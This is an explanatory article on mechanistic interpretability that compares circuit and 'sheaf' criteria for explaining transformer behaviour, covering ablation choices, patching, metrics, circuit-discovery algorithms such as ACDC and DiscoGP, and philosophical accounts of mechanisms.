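# Criteria for mechanistic explanations of neural networks: causal relevance and sufficiency in isolation

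## How researchers look for the part of a network behind a behaviour

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network by examining the computations inside it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program. A language model carries out too many computations for anyone to follow them all, so researchers usually pick one narrow behaviour and look for a small part of the network that accounts for it, though they disagree about what that part must do to count as an explanation.

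Suppose a researcher finds a few dozen components of a language model that matter for some task. If the researcher disturbs them, the model gets the task wrong. But the components also get the task wrong when the researcher runs them with the rest of the model switched off. Has the researcher explained how the model does the task?

Researchers disagree about whether a part of a network that cannot perform a task alone can still explain how the model performs it. Some think it can, because the components operate inside the full model and an explanation should describe them there. A part chosen because it causally affects the behaviour within the intact network is usually called a circuit. Others think such a part leaves out something the model needs. They want a part that is causally relevant and also performs the task alone, which some of them call a sheaf (unrelated to sheaves in mathematics).

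In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) re-tested circuits from earlier work and found that their performance in isolation often fell to near-random levels. By contrast, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a sheaf of only three connections that scores 86.7% on a task about names when everything else is set to zero.

Researchers follow a fairly settled routine, which *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) breaks into three steps. First, they choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a measure of success. Next, they divide the network into a graph of units. Then they repeatedly overwrite the units' values to find out which units the behaviour depends on.

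### The network as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates those numbers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, the model used in many of these studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

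A component does not hand its result to the next one in line. It adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which every later component takes as input. So at any position, the input to the tenth layer of GPT-2 small is

embedding + outputs of 108 earlier heads + outputs of 9 earlier MLP layers,

which makes 118 terms. After the last layer the model converts the sum into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and from these it computes probabilities for the next token.

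Writing the sum out in this way gives the computation graph, whose nodes are the components. A head in the tenth layer has an incoming arrow, or edge, from each of the 118 sources, including those many layers back, rather than a single edge from the ninth layer. Researchers often split a head's input further into query, key and value. The query and key determine which positions the head draws on, and the value determines what it copies from them. With this split, the tenth-layer head has 354 incoming edges, and GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 edges in total, according to Conmy and colleagues.

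The graph lets researchers run finer experiments than a diagram of layers would. They can overwrite a node, which changes what every later component receives from it, or a single edge, which changes what only one component receives. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that overwriting a node affects many causal pathways at once and may have unintended side effects.

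The residual stream is a sum, but each later term depends nonlinearly on the earlier ones. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that changing the stream at one layer alters what all the following layers add to it. A researcher therefore can't find the effect of removing a head just by subtracting its term from the sum, and has to run the model again. If hundreds of terms are removed at once, the remaining components may receive inputs unlike any they received in training. Much of the disagreement over circuits and sheaves is about how to interpret a failure under those conditions.

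### A task with two names

The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built such prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But the right name's average probability was only 49%, with the rest spread over the other name and every other token. Choosing between the two names is a separate task from deciding to produce a name at all. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads.

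To find the relevant components, researchers compare the normal prompt with an altered one. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". This is still grammatical, but no name repeats, so no answer is correct. A narrower alteration changes only the second "John" in the normal prompt to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

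The components researchers find depend on this choice, because the comparison reveals only those that respond differently to the two prompts. It misses a component that detects that the text is English or that a name comes next, because that component has the same value in both. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, encountered this problem with the three heads that copy the answer to the end of the sentence. Their experiments missed most of these heads when they altered the repeated name, but almost every version of the method found all three when they altered the two names in the opening clause.

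### Three ways to switch a part off

Switching off a component, or ablating it, means replacing what it carries with some other value. Three replacements are common:

- **Zero ablation** puts in zero, which removes the term from the sum.
- **Mean ablation** puts in the component's average value over a reference set of prompts.
- **Interchange ablation**, also called resample ablation, puts in the value the component takes on a different prompt, usually the altered one.

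A made-up head that outputs two numbers shows how much these differ. The first number raises the score of all names equally and is 5 on every IOI prompt. The second is how much the head favours Mary over John, which is +2 when the answer is Mary and −2 when the answer is John. On the normal prompt, where the answer is Mary, the head outputs (5, +2). Zero ablation changes this to (0, 0), mean ablation over an even mixture of Mary and John prompts changes it to (5, 0), and interchange with the prompt whose answer is John changes it to (5, −2). Only zero ablation removes the head's push towards producing a name.

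Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines which task a subgraph is tested on. If researchers replace the activations outside the subgraph with zeros, the subgraph must include whatever makes the model output a name. If they use mean activations instead, the subgraph only has to pick the right name, given that a name should come next.

Wang and colleagues tried replacing head outputs with zeros and got noisy results. They explained that zero is an arbitrary value because later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. If a head normally supplies about 5, setting its output to 0 does not simply turn it off. They instead used each head's mean output over the three-name prompts, computed separately for each template. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the information that some name repeats, which is half of what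 the model needs to solve the task. Mean ablation therefore also requires a choice about which information to keep.

Conmy and colleagues prefer interchange values, citing an earlier argument that zeros and averages both push a model too far from any activity it could have. An interchange value comes from a real prompt, so the component does produce it, but a mixture of values from two prompts might not occur in any single run.

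Yu and colleagues reject this criticism. They argue that patched values often retain traces of information about the original input, so only zeros show what a subgraph can do without help, and that the noise Wang and colleagues saw reflects a weakness in their circuit-finding method. They are right that (5, 0) is a form of help, but whether that help is improper depends on whether producing a name is part of the task. The worry about offsets also remains, because a subgraph can fail under zero ablation either because it lacks information about the task or because it lacks a constant that carries no such information, and the failure looks the same in both cases.

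### Patching in two directions

Researchers can also use interchange values to experiment on one component at a time. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves a component's value, and writes that value into a run on another prompt. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes this method using the statistics of cause and effect. In that framework, the component is a mediator between input and output, and its indirect effect is the change in some output measure when the researcher forces the component to a different value.

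Researchers can copy values in either direction. Noising puts an altered value into a normal run. If the model then stops preferring Mary, the original value was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a normal value into an altered run. If the model then prefers Mary again, that value was sufficient to restore the behaviour. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers by human preference, still lists noising as a measure of necessity and denoising as a measure of sufficiency. It lists zero ablation separately, as the effect of removing a component.

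The two directions are not mirror images. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with an imaginary mechanism that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Noising the head, the neuron or the embeddings breaks the behaviour, so noising finds every piece. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head does nothing by itself, because the word "Peace" is still missing, while the neuron's saved value already contains the results of everything upstream of it. (Noising has a blind spot of its own: where a backup can take over, disturbing one component may change little.)

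"Sufficient" here means something weaker than "able to run alone", because during denoising the rest of the network keeps running on the altered prompt and supplies everything the two prompts have in common. The same is true of the usual test of a whole subgraph, in which the researcher runs the normal prompt but gives every edge outside the subgraph its value from the altered prompt. Miller and colleagues note that this test has one advantage over pasting the subgraph's normal values into an altered run, which is that the information that distinguishes the normal prompt can reach the output only through the subgraph.

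*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines causal sufficiency by this test, which it describes as "activating the circuit alone". By a circuit in isolation, Yu and colleagues mean one with everything else set to zero. The two groups can reach opposite conclusions about the same subgraph while using nearly the same words.

### Measuring the output

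Finally, researchers choose how to score the subgraph's output. The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's, here Mary's minus John's. Researchers often average it over prompts and report it as a percentage of the full model's. KL divergence compares entire probability distributions. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the full model's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the subgraph's. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. Task accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer ranks first.

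These can disagree even when the vocabulary contains only "Mary" and "John". Take two prompts whose answer is Mary, and two subgraphs, A and B:

| | Logit difference, prompt 1 | Logit difference, prompt 2 | Average, as share of full model | Average KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3 | 3 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7% | 0.42 | 100% |
| B | 6.2 | −0.2 | 100% | 0.35 | 50% |

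A slightly prefers Mary both times, while B is very confident in the right answer once and wrong the other time. Even so, B matches the full model exactly by logit difference and is closer to it than A by KL divergence.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, at least while searching for a circuit. It adds up much as the residual stream does, so a head that adds one point to Mary's lead counts for one point whatever the other heads are doing, whereas the same contribution can change a probability a lot or hardly at all. The measure also leaves out components that raise both names equally. But if a model favours the wrong name, indiscriminate damage shrinks that name's lead, which looks like progress. Accuracy doesn't register contributions too small to change which name the model ranks first. Heimersheim and Nanda think accuracy is better suited to confirming a circuit than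 to finding one.

Yu and colleagues want to use it for confirmation. They object that outliers can distort an average logit difference, as happens with B, and that KL divergence over the full vocabulary penalises a subgraph for changes unrelated to the task. Conmy and colleagues still use KL divergence, which has the clear advantage of counting deviations in both directions. Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right name, so a circuit that omits them can achieve a larger logit difference than the full model.

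A score means little unless the reader knows which ablation and which measure produced it. Wang and colleagues' circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference when the missing heads are replaced with their mean activations. The three-edge sheaf scores 86.7% in accuracy when the missing edges are replaced with zeros. The two figures are almost identical, but they aren't comparable because both the measures and the ablations differ.

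## The two criteria stated precisely

Most later definitions start from three tests that Wang and colleagues set for their IOI circuit. Let M be the full model, C a circuit inside it, and F(C) the average logit difference on IOI prompts when every component outside C takes its mean value. One of these tests, faithfulness, requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. For their circuit of 26 heads, this difference is 0.46, and F(M) is 3.56.

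A faithful circuit can still leave out things the model uses. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical pathways, C₁ and C₂, either of which produces the answer. C₁ is perfectly faithful, yet an explanation that mentions only C₁ misses half the machinery. They therefore also ask for completeness. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where "\ K" means that the researcher ablates the components in K as well. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage. If K is C₁, nothing remains of the circuit, but the model still has C₂ and gets the answer right, so the gap is large.

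The whole model is trivially faithful and complete, so the last test, minimality, excludes unnecessary parts. For each component v in C, there must be some subset K of the other components for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. The choice of K matters because removing one of two redundant components may change nothing until the other has gone too.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. The gaps were small when they chose K at random or as a whole class of heads with the same role. But when they built up K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. Their circuit is therefore incomplete by their own definition. They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's score. Its faithfulness gap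 was only 0.1, smaller than the larger circuit's, even though random removals easily showed that it was incomplete.

When K is empty, the completeness formula reduces to faithfulness. When K is the whole circuit, the formula compares an empty circuit with the complement, which is the model without the circuit. If the empty circuit can't do the task, the complement must fail too. Yu and colleagues use only this complement test because they consider a random sample of subsets unreliable. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both the full formula and the complement test, and also adopts the latter. The complement test takes one experiment instead of millions, but it is much weaker, since a circuit can pass it and still behave quite differently from the model when part of the circuit is removed from both. Papers that report "completeness"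 may mean either the full formula or the complement test.

### Selecting edges by their effects

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, finds a circuit by deleting everything that seems not to matter. The researcher supplies the computation graph G, pairs of normal and altered prompts, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It starts with H, a copy of the whole graph, and orders the nodes from the output back to the input.
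2. At each node, it tries removing the incoming edges one at a time, by giving the edge its value from the altered prompt.
3. It measures how much the removal increases the KL divergence between the full model's output and H's output.
4. If the increase is less than τ, it deletes the edge permanently. Otherwise it puts the edge back.
5. It moves to the next node and stops when it has gone through them all.

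In symbols, an edge goes if D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ.

The comparison is with H, not the intact model. After the first deletion, ACDC tests every edge in a network that already contains some altered values, so the result can depend on the order of the tests, as Conmy and colleagues found on one of their tasks. The threshold only loosely limits the total divergence. The divergence starts at zero and each deletion adds less than τ, so 30,000 deletions at τ = 0.004 guarantee only a total below 120, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit has a divergence of 0.44. The researcher therefore has to test the finished circuit separately.

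The choice of threshold strongly affects which heads ACDC finds. With τ = 0.0575, it found nine heads for IOI, all among Wang and colleagues' 26, but missed the heads that lower the correct name's score. With τ near 0.004, it kept 443 edges, and the resulting circuit included the missing heads and several that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

ACDC needs a fresh run of the model for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects at once:

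effect of an edge ≈ (altered value − normal value) · (gradient of the score with respect to that edge)

The gradient measures how fast the score changes as the edge's value changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass produce the estimates for all edges, and the researcher keeps the k edges with the largest absolute estimates. All the estimates are for the intact model, so this method is closer than ACDC to causal relevance in the full network. But they assume that the score changes linearly with the edge's value. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects. The method also cannot use KL divergence as the score, because its gradient is zero when the model is unchanged.

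Edge Pruning, introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), chooses all the edges together. It gives each edge a number z between 0 and 1, and the edge then carries z × (normal value) + (1 − z) × (altered value). Training adjusts these numbers to keep the output close to the full model's while pushing most of them towards 0, and the algorithm rounds them at the end. ACDC and attribution patching score each edge by the effect of disturbing it, whereas Edge Pruning looks for a set of edges that is jointly sufficient in context. The result of each method is called a circuit.

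### Training a subgraph to work alone

DiscoGP (Yu et al., 2024) also learns which edges to keep, but it sets the contribution of each excluded edge to zero. It can mask individual weights (the numbers the network learned in training) as well as edges.

Each edge or weight has a trainable number l. At every training step the algorithm adds random noise to l, squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and keeps the item if it comes out above one half:

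s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / T), with m = 1 if s > 0.5 and m = 0 otherwise

Here σ is the sigmoid function, U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and T controls how sharply s moves towards 0 or 1. The noise is distributed so that the chance of keeping the item is exactly σ(l). A hard choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so during the backward pass the algorithm treats m as though it were s. Gradient descent can then train the mask while the model's weights stay fixed.

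Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- **Fidelity:** −Σ log p_m(ŷ | x), summed over prompts x. Here ŷ is the full model's answer and p_m is the probability that the masked model gives it.
- **Completeness:** −Σ Σ (1/n) log p_c(y | x), summed over prompts and over the n possible answers y. Here p_c is the probability that the complement gives to each answer.
- **Sparsity:** the average of σ(l) over all weights plus its average over all edges, which is the share of each that the algorithm expects to keep.

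IOI has two possible answers, so n = 2. If the complement gives each name a probability of 50%, the completeness loss for that prompt is log 2, or about 0.69. If it still gives Mary 99%, the loss is 2.31. The loss is also 2.31 if the complement gives John 99%, because it increases with preference for either name, correct or incorrect.

The losses resemble Wang and colleagues' three criteria, but the algorithm trades them off against one another, so the researcher still has to check whether the finished subgraph meets each criterion. The fidelity loss is less demanding than KL divergence in one respect, because it concerns only the answer and keeps falling as the masked model becomes more certain, even if the full model was unsure. A subgraph that passes gets less help from the rest of the network than an ACDC circuit does, but it has to reproduce less of the model's output.

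In 2024 Yu and colleagues called the result a circuit and its ability to work alone "functional faithfulness". Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, noted that "circuit" already had several meanings and defined a "sheaf" as a set of edges and weights that preserves the behaviour when run in isolation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* keeps the term "sheaf" but masks only edges, partly to simplify the mathematics and to match earlier methods. It also makes causal contribution part of the definition, whereas the 2025 version leaves this to the completeness loss.

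The change affects what a count of edges means, because a sheaf made only of edges keeps every weight in the components it passes through. Even a sheaf with three edges may therefore leave a lot to explain. The three-edge IOI sheaf runs from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output, and that MLP layer alone has about 4.7 million weights.

### Which conditions imply which

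These methods involve four conditions on a part of the network:

| Condition | Experiment | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Disturb the part in the intact model | The output changes noticeably |
| Necessity | Ablate the part in the intact model | The behaviour disappears |
| Sufficiency in context | Give everything outside the part mean or interchange values | The behaviour survives |
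| Standalone sufficiency | Set everything outside the part to zero | The behaviour survives |

A necessary part is causally relevant, because removing it changes the output enough to lose the behaviour. But a part can be causally relevant without being necessary. For example, a head might slightly increase the lead of "Mary" even though the model would still give the right answer without it.

Necessity doesn't imply either kind of sufficiency. A component that detects the repeated name may be necessary and still be unable to output "Mary" without other components. Sufficiency doesn't imply necessity either, because a second pathway may be able to produce the same output. A group of edges can pass any of these tests even if some of its edges don't matter, so researchers also require the group to be minimal or sparse.

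A part that works alone can fail in context. Suppose a network computes ReLU(A + D), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. A is +1 or −1, equally often, and the network should output 1 when A is +1 and 0 when A is −1. D is 0 when A is +1, and −2 when A is −1. The full network gets both cases right, and so does A alone, with D set to zero. But if D is set to its mean, −1, the output is 0 in both cases. The same happens under interchange ablation if the researcher takes D from the opposite case.

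So {A} has standalone sufficiency but not sufficiency in context. A sheaf must be causally relevant, which makes it a circuit in the loose sense, but it can fail the faithfulness test that researchers usually apply to circuits. Standalone sufficiency can fairly be called the stricter criterion because testing it removes more of the network, but it doesn't logically imply sufficiency in context.

### A component that never changes

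The opposite mismatch is more familiar. For example, a network could perform the same task by computing ReLU(A + B − 2), where A is again +1 or −1 and B is always 2.

| | Output when A = +1 | Output when A = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 0 |
| B at its mean, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B from another prompt, also 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B at zero | 0 | 0 |

Mean and interchange ablation of B don't change the output, so ACDC would delete B at any threshold and return the circuit {A}. Zero ablation of B fixes the output at 0, so the sheaf has to be {A, B}. Whether B counts as necessary, or even as causally relevant, also depends on the choice of ablation.

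The two definitions of a sheaf also give different results here. If the mask can remove weights, including the −2, the algorithm can drop both B and the −2. This leaves ReLU(A), which does the task perfectly. The sheaf is then {A} again, though it works in a way that the original network never does.

The best explanation would include both A and B, and say that B is a fixed offset that doesn't help tell the two cases apart. A is enough to explain why the output differs between the cases, but B helps explain why the network can output 1 at all, and anyone predicting the effect of changing B needs to know about it. A bare list of components can't express this, whichever criterion produced the list.

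Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on two small transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs. Some components depended only on the positions of the tokens, which were the same in the normal and altered prompts. ACDC found none of these components until they randomised the positions in the altered prompts. With zero ablation, it recovered both programs' circuits exactly. One of the programs reverses a list, which requires information about position, so leaving those components out would have been a mistake.

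Even zero ablation can leave a constant value in place. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines zero ablation as zeroing a component at every position except the first. The paper keeps the value at the first position because it doesn't depend on the prompt and so conveys no information about the input.

### The arguments over zero ablation

Yu and colleagues' complaint that patched values retain information is more convincing for interchange values than for means. An interchange value comes from a prompt that shares nearly all its words with the normal one, so it can contain a lot of information about the normal prompt. A mean is the same for every prompt in its group, and in Wang and colleagues' setup it can contain information only about which sentence template the prompt uses.

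In their 2025 paper, Yu and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between patched and normal values, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. On IOI it averaged 0.943 for mean ablation and 0.996 for interchange ablation, and they conclude that patched components may retain a lot of information about the task. But high similarity shows only that most of the signal survives patching, and the surviving part may not help to choose the right name. Suppose a head outputs (50, +2) when the answer is Mary and (50, −2) when it is John. The similarity between these outputs is 0.997, even though the only number that distinguishes the names has the opposite sign.

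Their other argument is that, for nearly all purposes, "circuits are not worth discovering if they cannot operate by themselves". A part that runs alone can be useful in ways that other parts aren't. For instance, when Yu and colleagues merged the sheaves for two grammar tasks, the combined sheaf could usually perform both. Standalone sufficiency is clearly the right test for extracting a working module. It is less clearly right for describing how the full model does the task, since in the example above A carries the answer whether or not it could work without B.

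Critics reply that the zeros may damage a subgraph. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that a zero can be highly unusual for a component and so send a strong signal of its own. In the example, setting B to zero affects the output exactly as lowering A by 2 would. The paper argues that the mean is a better stand-in for missing information because it is the best general guess at an unknown value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments but repeats them with means to check whether the findings hold.

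In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation required more components to maintain good performance, probably because the zeros pushed later components outside their normal range. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found a similar difference for ACDC on IOI at a single threshold, where the algorithm kept an average of 353 edges with interchange values and 2,195 with zeros. These counts don't show how many of the extra edges carry task information and how many only supply constants.

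The effect can be drastic in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested circuits by zeroing between 71% and 95% of the edges, and accuracy fell to 0.5% or less in models with at least 410 million parameters. With mean ablation, accuracy across the models was between 14% and 68%. The paper attributes the collapse under zero ablation to activations unlike any in a normal run. When a selected component kept all its outgoing edges, accuracy under zero ablation was between 35% and 90% in the same large models.

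Zeroing most of a network doesn't always make its performance collapse, since DiscoGP's sheaves do their tasks with the great majority of edges set to zero. But DiscoGP trains its mask with edges zeroed in this way, so it can select edges that compensate for the damage. Its success shows that a subgraph can do the task alone, but doesn't show whether the model normally does it that way.

A control experiment by Conmy and colleagues gives some reason to worry about this. They scrambled the weights of a small model so that it could no longer do the task, then ran several search methods on it, where a good method should find nothing. Two methods that used zeros as replacement values, one of which learns a mask much as DiscoGP does, still found subgraphs that came closer to the original model's output. The mask-learning method also did this with interchange values, but to a lesser extent. All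 the methods did much better on the unscrambled model, so their results were not just artifacts of the search. The experiment also predates DiscoGP and its completeness loss. Still, a search method that can make partial progress on a scrambled network needs a control of this kind.

Conmy and colleagues' other comparisons gave mixed results. Using zeros worked perfectly on the compiled programs, which were not trained, so later components could not have learned to rely on an average value. On IOI, using zeros lowered ACDC's score for recovering Wang and colleagues' circuit from 0.87 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But Wang and colleagues had found that circuit by patching, so the comparison favours methods that patch in a similar way.

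One way to investigate a failure under zero ablation is to replace the zeros with constants that are the same for every prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* does this by searching for constants that keep the model's performance as high as possible. If the subgraph now works, it wasn't missing information about the particular prompt. The constants might still help with the task in general, because constants fitted to IOI prompts can make the model more likely to produce a name. Taking the constants from ordinary text instead could exclude that help. If the subgraph still works, the zeros had probably removed only an offset, as they do with B.

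## What philosophy of science and neuroscience require of a mechanism

Philosophers of science also disagree about parts like B, which a system needs but which never change while it works. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, discuss a bicycle's bottom bracket, the housing in the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. The bicycle won't move without it, but it does nothing while the rider pedals. The three philosophers count it as part of the mechanism that turns pedalling into motion. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, instead compare it to the oxygen around a burning match. A forest fire needs the oxygen, but the oxygen isn't a step between the match and the fire.

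Craver and colleagues define a mechanism as a collection of things whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. Only some parts of a system belong to the mechanism for a given behaviour. Couch's *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* gives the example of the eye, which contains receptors that respond to light and waste products that float through the fluid. Only the receptors help to explain colour vision. Philosophers call the relation between a mechanism and its working parts constitutive relevance.

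### Changing the part and engaging the whole

The best-known account of this relation is mutual manipulability, from Carl Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. Craver holds that three conditions are enough to show that X belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour:

1. X is part of the system.
2. Some change to X's activity changes the system's behaviour.
3. Some change to the system's behaviour changes X's activity.

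The roundworm *C. elegans*, for example, backs up when something touches its head. To test whether a neuron called ALML is part of the mechanism, a biologist can disable it and see whether the worm still backs up, or stimulate it and see whether the worm backs up without a touch. The biologist can also touch the worm's head and record whether the neuron fires.

All these experiments use a whole worm. Stimulating ALML makes the worm back up only because its other neurons and its muscles still work, and nobody expects the neuron to produce anything like this behaviour alone in a dish. Mutual manipulability does not require a part to work in isolation, so it supports the circuit criterion over the sheaf criterion. But it is somewhat stricter than causal relevance alone, because the part must also respond when the behaviour occurs.

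B meets only half of this test. Setting it to zero changes the output, but its value is 2 whether or not the network is producing a 1. In his 2007 book, Craver treats a part as irrelevant if it fails both halves, and as undecided if it passes only one.

### The trouble with intervening on a whole

Craver took the idea of an intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation. To find out whether one thing affects another, an experimenter has to change the first without also changing the second by some other route. Baumgartner and other critics argue that this is impossible when the first thing is a whole and the second is one of its parts. The worm's backing up, for example, consists of the activity of its neurons and muscles. Changing the behavior means changing some of that activity, so an experimenter can't change the behavior and then look for a separate effect on the neurons and muscles.

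In their 2021 revision, Craver and colleagues treat the behaviour as a process that runs from an input (the touch) to an output (the backward movement). On this view, a part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the two, and the experimenter engages the whole by supplying the input. The three experiments on the worm stay the same, but Craver and colleagues now describe each as an ordinary test of cause and effect rather than as an intervention on a whole.

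They also require the part's activity to be of the same kind and in an overlapping range across the experiments. Brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation can make it fire so fast that it dies. But brushing the head never kills the neuron, so these two results together don't show that ALML lies on a causal path from brushing to cell death.

This version fits language models well, with the prompt as the input, the next token as the output, and the heads and MLP layers between them. The matching condition gives some support to interchange ablation, because the interchange value is one the component takes on another prompt. It doesn't rule out zero ablation, since Craver and colleagues also accept experiments that delete a part.

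Baumgartner and Casini object that the revision turns constitutive relevance into ordinary causation, and *Rethinking interlevel experiments* raises the same objection. The objection probably matters more to philosophers than to interpretability researchers. *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation* argues that the steps between an input and an output explain something whether or not anyone calls them components, because we can learn from them under what conditions the input will keep producing the output.

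The revised test can confirm a part but can't exclude one, which is a more serious problem for circuit research. In 2007 Craver used mutual manipulability to exclude the changes in blood flow that accompany mental tasks, arguing that people can still do the task when an experimenter prevents the increase in blood flow. Under the revised account, that result no longer justifies the exclusion, because a genuine part can also fail the test. Either kidney can on its own regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one usually has no visible effect. ACDC deletes an edge whenever removing it makes little difference, so it could delete a genuine part of a circuit for the same reason.

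Baumgartner and Casini also describe a system in which a part passes every experiment without ever carrying anything from input to output. It has two components, X and Y, and Y is on whenever the input is on. The rest depends on background conditions:

| Background | X is on | The output is on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | when X and Y are both on |
| 2 | only if an experimenter stimulates it | when X is on |
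| 3 | when the input is on | when Y is on |

Suppose an experimenter suppresses X in background 1, stimulates it in background 2 and records from it in background 3. All three experiments give the expected result. But X responds to the input only in background 3, where X has no effect on the output.

The experimenter can avoid this mistake by holding Y at the value it had before the input changed and checking whether changing the input still changes the output. In this example, it never does. The usual test of a whole circuit similarly holds everything outside the circuit at its values from the altered prompt. Patching components one at a time on different prompts could lead a researcher to make the same mistake, which is a good reason to require sufficiency in context as well as causal relevance.

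### Parts that are jointly sufficient

Couch has a different objection to Craver's account. He argues that being able to manipulate a behaviour through a part is evidence that the part is relevant, but doesn't define relevance. He proposes a definition based on J. L. Mackie's theory of causes. A component is a part of some collection that is sufficient for the behaviour. The component isn't sufficient by itself, but the collection wouldn't be sufficient without it. Other collections may be sufficient too. Jens Harbecke independently developed a similar view, known as a regularity account.

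This works well for the kidneys. Each kidney and its blood supply form a sufficient collection with nothing superfluous in it, so both kidneys are components even though the body can manage with only one. The waste products in the eye are not components, because any sufficient collection that includes them is still sufficient without them.

The regularity account is closer to the sheaf criterion, because it requires the parts to be jointly sufficient for the behaviour. Parts are sufficient in this sense if the behaviour occurs whenever they are all present, so their sufficiency depends on which cases the researcher considers. In the network with the constant B, the smallest sufficient collection is {A} if the researcher considers only ordinary inputs, and {A, B} if the researcher also includes cases in which B is zero. The regularity account therefore leaves open whether it requires sufficiency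 in context or standalone sufficiency.

It can also leave several collections to choose from. Mierau, Harbecke and Schmidt, in *Uncovering Constitutive-Mechanistic Models in the Cognitive and Biological Sciences*, wrote a program that searches tables of on-and-off data for every mechanism that fits. In one of their examples, H is on exactly when D and E are both on, I is on exactly when F and G are both on, and J is on exactly when H and I are both on. Four collections are then minimally sufficient for J:

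{H, I}, {D, E, I}, {F, G, H} and {D, E, F, G}.

The table can't show whether D and E affect J through H or by some other route. Mierau and colleagues found that the number of possible models rises steeply with the number of factors, and they conclude that narrowing the models further has to be partly pragmatic.

Neural network researchers are in a better position, because they can force H off while D and E stay on and see whether J goes off too. But this is the kind of experiment Craver describes. Even someone who defines a component by joint sufficiency has to manipulate the system to find out which sufficient collection it uses.

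### Silenced birds and mice

Neuroscientists often combine two such manipulations into one claim. If silencing a group of neurons stops a behaviour and stimulating the group produces it, they may call the neurons "necessary and sufficient" for the behaviour. Critics object that, read literally, this means the behaviour occurs when and only when the neurons are active. The experiments show only that activity in these neurons is enough when the rest of the nervous system is working, and that the behaviour fails when the neurons are silenced in that particular way. The phrase is harmless as shorthand for these two results, but they don't show whether the neurons could produce the behaviour by themselves.

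Even evidence that a component is necessary for a behavior can mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Suddenly silencing the region disrupted singing at once, but permanently destroying it caused only a temporary deficit. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so it doesn't isolate what the region itself does.

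Ablation in a neural network resembles the sudden silencing, because later components receive an unfamiliar input while the weights stay fixed. Later components do sometimes compensate within a single run, which researchers call self-repair, but the nearest equivalent of waiting for the bird to recover would be to retrain the rest of the network after the ablation. Recovery would then show that the network can learn to do without the part, but the intact network might still have been using it.

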